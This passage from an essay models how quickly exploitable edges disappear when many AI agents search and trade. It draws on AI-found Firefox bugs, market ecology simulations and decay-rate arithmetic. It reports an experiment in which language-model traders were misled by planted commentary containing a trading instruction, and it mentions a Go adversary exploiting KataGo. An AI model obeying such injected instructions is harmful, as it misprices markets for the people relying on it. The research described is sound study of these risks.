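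Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that a stronger Anthropic model found 271 of the bugs fixed in one version of Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

Mozilla had also blocked some flaws as a group instead of fixing them one at a time. After several researchers escaped Firefox's protections by altering certain shared objects in its code, Mozilla locked those objects by default. Records of the AI model's work show that it tried the same route many times and always failed. The change also protected Firefox against attacks of this kind that nobody had tried yet, whereas retraining KataGo on ring-shaped groups never gave it such broad protection.

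The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argues that software defects are "finite" and that defenders can eventually find them all. This is reasonable for unchanging code, but every new feature can add flaws. Mozilla plans to have AI check code changes as developers make them. Go strategies are also finite in principle, but there are far too many to check one by one, and nine rounds of training did not exhaust even the variations on a single trick.

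Many software projects have fewer people to make repairs than Mozilla does. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its wider search for software flaws, gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious bug. But by 22 May, open-source developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and some developers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. If the two-week average covers only bugs that already have a patch, it will rise as the slower repairs come in. Five months into Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in 113 software projects.

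A patch does not protect people until they install it. A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers can avoid this delay by replacing the old model with a retrained one for every customer at once, but any new weakness in the retrained model would also reach all of them at once.

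## Estimating how long an edge lasts among many AI agents

Crowding, account restrictions, rule changes and retraining can threaten the same edge at once, so its expected life depends on how fast each of them works. Two older theories of changing markets explain part of this, though both focus on competition between traders.

### The adaptive markets hypothesis

The efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices reflect all available information. Behavioural economists object that fear and greed move prices too. In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, Lo (2004) tried to reconcile the two views with ideas from evolution. People trade by rules of thumb and revise them after losses, and competition removes traders whose rules work badly. A market's efficiency therefore depends on who is trading in it and changes as conditions change.

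On this view an edge has no natural lifespan. It can disappear when competitors arrive and return when they leave.

*What We Can Learn from Andrew Lo's Adaptive Markets* (2017), Laurence Siegel's book review in Advisor Perspectives, takes the main prediction of Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis to be that some prices are more accurate than others. Nearly everyone agrees on the value of a ten-year US government bond, but few people agree on the value of an ancient Greek vase, so vases should offer more edges. Siegel objects that the hypothesis is a set of observations and not a theory, because it doesn't explain how prices form and no experiment could clearly disprove it. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) adds that most investors care about much more than survival. Lo's principles also give no way to calculate how long an edge will last.

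### Market ecology

Farmer and Lo described markets as an evolving ecology of strategies in a joint paper, *Frontiers of finance*, and Farmer turned the idea into equations. Market ecology treats a strategy as a species and the money invested in it as its population. In Farmer's model, leaving aside money that arrives for reasons other than profit, the capital in strategy j grows at the rate

m<sub>j</sub> + g<sub>1j</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2j</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + …

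Here c<sub>1</sub> is the capital in strategy 1, and g<sub>1j</sub> is how much each dollar of it adds to or subtracts from strategy j's growth. The term m<sub>j</sub> covers profit from other sources, such as dividends. In the equation, crowding is a negative effect of strategy j's capital on its own growth. Two strategies compete if each lowers the other's growth, and one preys on the other if it grows at the other's expense. Two strategies can also raise each other's growth.

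Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated three strategies that divide their money between a stock and a bond. Value investors buy the stock when it looks cheap compared with its expected dividends. Trend followers buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Noise traders value the stock much as value investors do, but with a large random error. The number of shares each strategy wants to hold is

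(Wλ/p) × [tanh(aφ) + ½]

where W is the strategy's wealth, p the share price, λ its borrowing limit, φ its buying signal and a how strongly it responds to that signal. The tanh function keeps the response between −1 and 1. With λ = 1 and no signal either way, a strategy puts half its wealth in the stock. The price settles where total demand equals the fixed supply of shares. Each strategy's wealth is then multiplied by 1 + fπ, where π is its return and f is 1 if it simply reinvests, or more if success attracts outside money.

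On average, wealth drifted towards a balance in which all three strategies earned 2.05% a year, barely more than the 2% from buying and holding the stock. Near that balance, crowding reduced trend followers' returns more than twenty times as strongly as noise traders'. Extra money in any strategy helped the other two. But when value investors held 55% of the wealth, additional trend followers hurt them, so whether two strategies help each other can change over time.

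The drift was so slow that after 200 simulated years the division of wealth was often still more than 20% away from the balance, because luck outweighed small differences in performance. If a strategy's Sharpe ratio is 0.1 higher than the market's, it takes about (2/0.1)² = 400 years of returns for that difference to reach two standard deviations.

In *How market ecology, leverage and network dynamics explain market malfunction*, a set of slides published by the Bank of Canada, MacGee (2021) objects that people, unlike most animals, look ahead. Traders can therefore change strategies as soon as they expect a new policy or cheaper computers. The three strategies are fixed in advance, and MacGee also asks why nobody enters with a new one if the mispricing is predictable.

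A newer simulation, *FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), only partly addresses this. It has 20 types of trader compete, including some built on language models. Money moves towards profitable types, shifts between types through imitation and experiment, and responds to random shocks. Language-model traders came to dominate after bad news, while the population was more varied after good news, so a strategy's success depended on events and on its rivals. But the model's "innovation" term only moves money among the existing 20 types. The profits are also far from realistic, since one forecasting program gained 674% in a single simulated day.

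### A model with several causes

None of these models accounts for counterparties closing accounts or venues rewriting their rules. A simpler model can include both, though the rates used here are illustrative, not measured.

Let crowding end edges at a rate of 0.02 a month, restrictions at 0.30 and rule changes at 0.05. If the causes are independent, the rates add up to 0.37, and the share of edges still open after t months is e<sup>−0.37t</sup>. The half-life, meaning here the time in which half of a group of edges disappear, is

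ln 2 / 0.37 ≈ 1.9 months.

Meng and Chen add rates in the same way, but their half-life describes how fast one edge's return shrinks.

Each agent's access to an opportunity counts as a separate edge in this model, because a bookmaker that restricts one customer leaves the odds open to others. Restrictions cause 0.30/0.37, or 81%, of the endings. Removing them would lengthen the half-life from 1.9 months to about 9.9, while removing crowding would lengthen it only to 2.0. A forecaster should therefore spend most effort on the fastest cause, even if another has been researched more.

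### When discovery outpaces response

Agents also keep finding new edges. The number of open edges levels off when as many end each month as begin. That level equals the discovery rate divided by the total ending rate. With 10 new edges a month and an ending rate of 0.37 per month, about 27 are open at any time.

| Change | New edges a month | Ending rate a month | Edges open | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
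| None | 10 | 0.37 | 27 | 1.9 months |
| Discovery and response both double | 20 | 0.74 | 27 | 0.9 months |
| Discovery triples, response doubles | 30 | 0.74 | 41 | 0.9 months |
| Discovery doubles, response triples | 20 | 1.11 | 18 | 0.6 months |

Counterparties can lose as much as before, or more, even when edges have a shorter half-life. If each open edge costs them $1,000 a month, their losses stay at about $27,000 a month when the discovery and response rates both double. If discovery triples and response doubles, losses rise to about $40,500 a month, although each edge lasts half as long as before.

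Faster responses can also discourage agents from searching for edges. At an ending rate of 0.37 per month, an edge lasts 2.7 months on average and earns $2,700. At 0.74 it earns $1,350, so an agent that must spend $2,000 to find one would stop looking. If AI cut the cost of finding an edge to $1,000, searching would be profitable again.

The supply of mistakes sets another limit. A faster searcher first works through old unnoticed mistakes, and after that can find only as many as counterparties make. If they make 12 a month, a discovery rate of 20 a month eventually falls to 12, and with an ending rate of 0.74 the number of open edges falls to about 16.

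Software security is the closest real comparison. Anthropic reported serious bugs to open-source developers much faster than the developers patched them, even though it was trying to help. Nobody has published counts of how often market edges are discovered and responded to.

### Where the assumptions fail

The 9.9-month half-life applies if nothing else changes when restrictions stop. But bettors who could stake freely would crowd into the best odds, and bookmakers would have more reason to redesign their products, as New Jersey's casinos did when they could not bar card counters. If the monthly rate rose to 0.10 for crowding and 0.15 for rule changes, the half-life would be 2.8 months.

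The rates also change over an edge's life. A bookmaker knows little about a new customer, so the risk of restriction starts low and rises as the bets accumulate. Frequent betting reveals skill sooner, so the risk depends more on the number of bets than on the time elapsed. Crowding may instead slow down over time. The published stock predictors seem to have lost much of their return early and then levelled off. Scholl and colleagues cite research in which a market's distance from efficiency shrinks over time t in proportion to t<sup>−α</sup>, with α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a mispricing that halves between the first month and the fourth doesn't halve again until the sixteenth.

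Differences between edges cause a similar slowdown. Suppose half of all new edges end at a rate of 0.60 per month and half at 0.14. The average is still 0.37, but after six months 23% are open, compared with 11% if every edge ended at the average rate, because most of the survivors are edges with the lower rate. With 10 discoveries a month, 44 edges would be open instead of 27.

Counting edges can mislead when some earn much more than others. If one new edge in ten earns $10,000 a month, the other nine earn $100 each, and all end at the same rate of 0.37, the open edges earn about $29,500 a month in total. If the large ones attract attention and end at a rate of 1.00 while the small ones end at 0.30, the number of open edges rises from 27 to 31, but their total profit falls to $13,000 a month.

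The hardest assumption to defend is that responses create no new weaknesses. In Farmer's model, exploiting one pattern can produce another. If a price predictably rises 2% every Friday, a single trader profits most by buying on Thursday until Friday's rise is only 1%. That buying creates a 1% rise on Thursday, which someone else can exploit by buying on Wednesday.

If each edge that ends creates an average of b new ones, the number open becomes

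discovery rate / [ending rate × (1 − b)].

With b = 0.2 there are 34 open edges, and with b = 0.5 there are 54. Once b reaches 1, the number grows without limit and faster responses no longer help. When retraining goes in circles, b is 1 because each fix opens another weakness. Closing an account probably has a much lower b, unless the customer can return under another name.

### How AI agents differ from earlier traders

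Rates measured on people may not apply to AI agents, for at least five reasons.

| Difference | Rates it would probably change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can copy a working agent exactly | Faster crowding, and faster response when a developer replaces a weak model everywhere | Adapting a Go adversary to an updated KataGo took less than a tenth of the computing already spent on that adversary |
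| Many agents share a model | Faster crowding, and less discovery per agent | Experiments show correlated errors |
| Agents work quickly | Faster discovery, and faster response where no person has to approve it | AI found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks, but many smaller projects patch slowly |
| Agents and platforms can keep complete records | Faster restriction, but only if they use the records | AI buyers often went back to sellers who had cheated them |
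| Entry is cheaper | Faster discovery and crowding | Trading programs on the Base network nearly doubled during one boom |

Only the last row comes from a real market, and it covers trading programs in general, not language models. Xia and colleagues call it "mechanistically plausible" that edges decay faster when agents use similar models, which fairly summarizes the evidence on crowding.

Experiments on shared models are more informative. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet on the answers to factual questions. When one copy was wrong, the others usually were too, with an average correlation of 0.70 between their errors. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

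N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation. For ten agents this gives 10/7.3, or about 1.4, and forty agents did no better. Copies of different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 forecasters. Training on human preferences, a common way to make models more helpful, increased the correlation.

If searching for edges works the same way, a thousand copies of one model would find few more edges than a handful would, and they would all crowd into the ones they found. Whether it does is very uncertain, because the questions were about common misconceptions, on which models may be especially likely to share errors. Searching also involves chance and private data, which could lead copies to different edges.

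Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that trading decisions were more strongly correlated between more capable models, after removing the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value. They tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios. Averaging over any number of models could cut the variance of the remaining part only from 0.021 to about 0.010. Seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs to compare, so the link with capability needs a larger test.

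Ross and colleagues put language-model traders into a simulated market. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the traders' share of the market grew. When all the traders read commentary that wrongly described the value estimate as 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the test partly measured whether they followed instructions. Even so, the experiment shows how a mistake shared by many agents could create an edge for anyone who avoids it.

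Siegel's review gives an evolutionary example of the same logic. Animals can nest in a valley, where their young survive sunshine, or on a mountain, where they survive rain. It is sunny 75% of the time, so the valley is the best choice for each animal, but a population that nests only there dies out the first time it rains. Likewise, the best available model may be the right choice for each user and still leave all of them exposed to the same flaw.

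Cheaper entry weakens one of Farmer's reasons for expecting markets to adjust slowly, which is that funds take time to build up capital. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests its profits needs about 30 years to grow from $1 million to $1 billion. A company whose agents already manage customers' accounts could put $1 billion into a new strategy in a day. It would still have to test the strategy first, which takes four years for a good strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and three months for one with a ratio of 4. AI is therefore more likely to shorten the life of edges that recur often enough to test quickly.

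AI agents may also learn in larger steps than human traders. Lo's traders revise their rules after each loss, but a language model's internal settings stay the same until its developer retrains it. Unless the agent keeps and uses a record of its losses, its response rate is near zero between updates and then jumps for every customer at once. A smooth rate fitted to human traders would not capture this pattern.

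The historical record is also selective. It covers published stock predictors, bettors who described their restrictions, and bots whose trades were public. Edges that their owners kept secret may have lasted much longer. The record also contains few cases in which many learning agents competed with one another, so even accurate figures for how quickly past edges disappeared would be a weak guide to such a market.

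### The data needed to estimate the rates

A useful study would follow a group of edges from discovery to the end and record:

- when each agent found an edge, when it first and last traded on it, and which edges were still open when the study finished
- why each edge ended, including cases in which the agent simply stopped trading
- the monthly profit after costs and the amount staked
- who traded with whom, who owned each agent and which model it used
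- the dates of restrictions, rule changes and model updates, and any new weaknesses that followed
- how many agents searched without success, and what their searches cost

Each cause's rate is then the number of edges it ended divided by the total time all the edges were open. Suppose researchers observe 100 edges for a combined 270 months, and restrictions end 81 of them, rule changes 14 and crowding 5. The estimated rates are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02 a month. The crowding estimate is imprecise because, with only five events, its standard error is nearly half the estimate. Leaving out edges that are still open would make every estimated rate too high.

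These figures would still not show what happens when a counterparty changes its policy. A venue could find out by first introducing a new rule in randomly chosen markets. If that is impossible, MacGee suggests adjusting a simulation to match the current economy and estimating how much a new entrant would earn.

Scholl and colleagues attribute the shortage of empirical work on market ecology to a lack of records showing who traded with whom. Regulators may be able to obtain such records, and bookmakers already know which customers they have restricted. But neither can see an edge before somebody trades on it, so the dates when agents discovered their edges would have to come from the agents' operators, who have good reason to keep them secret.
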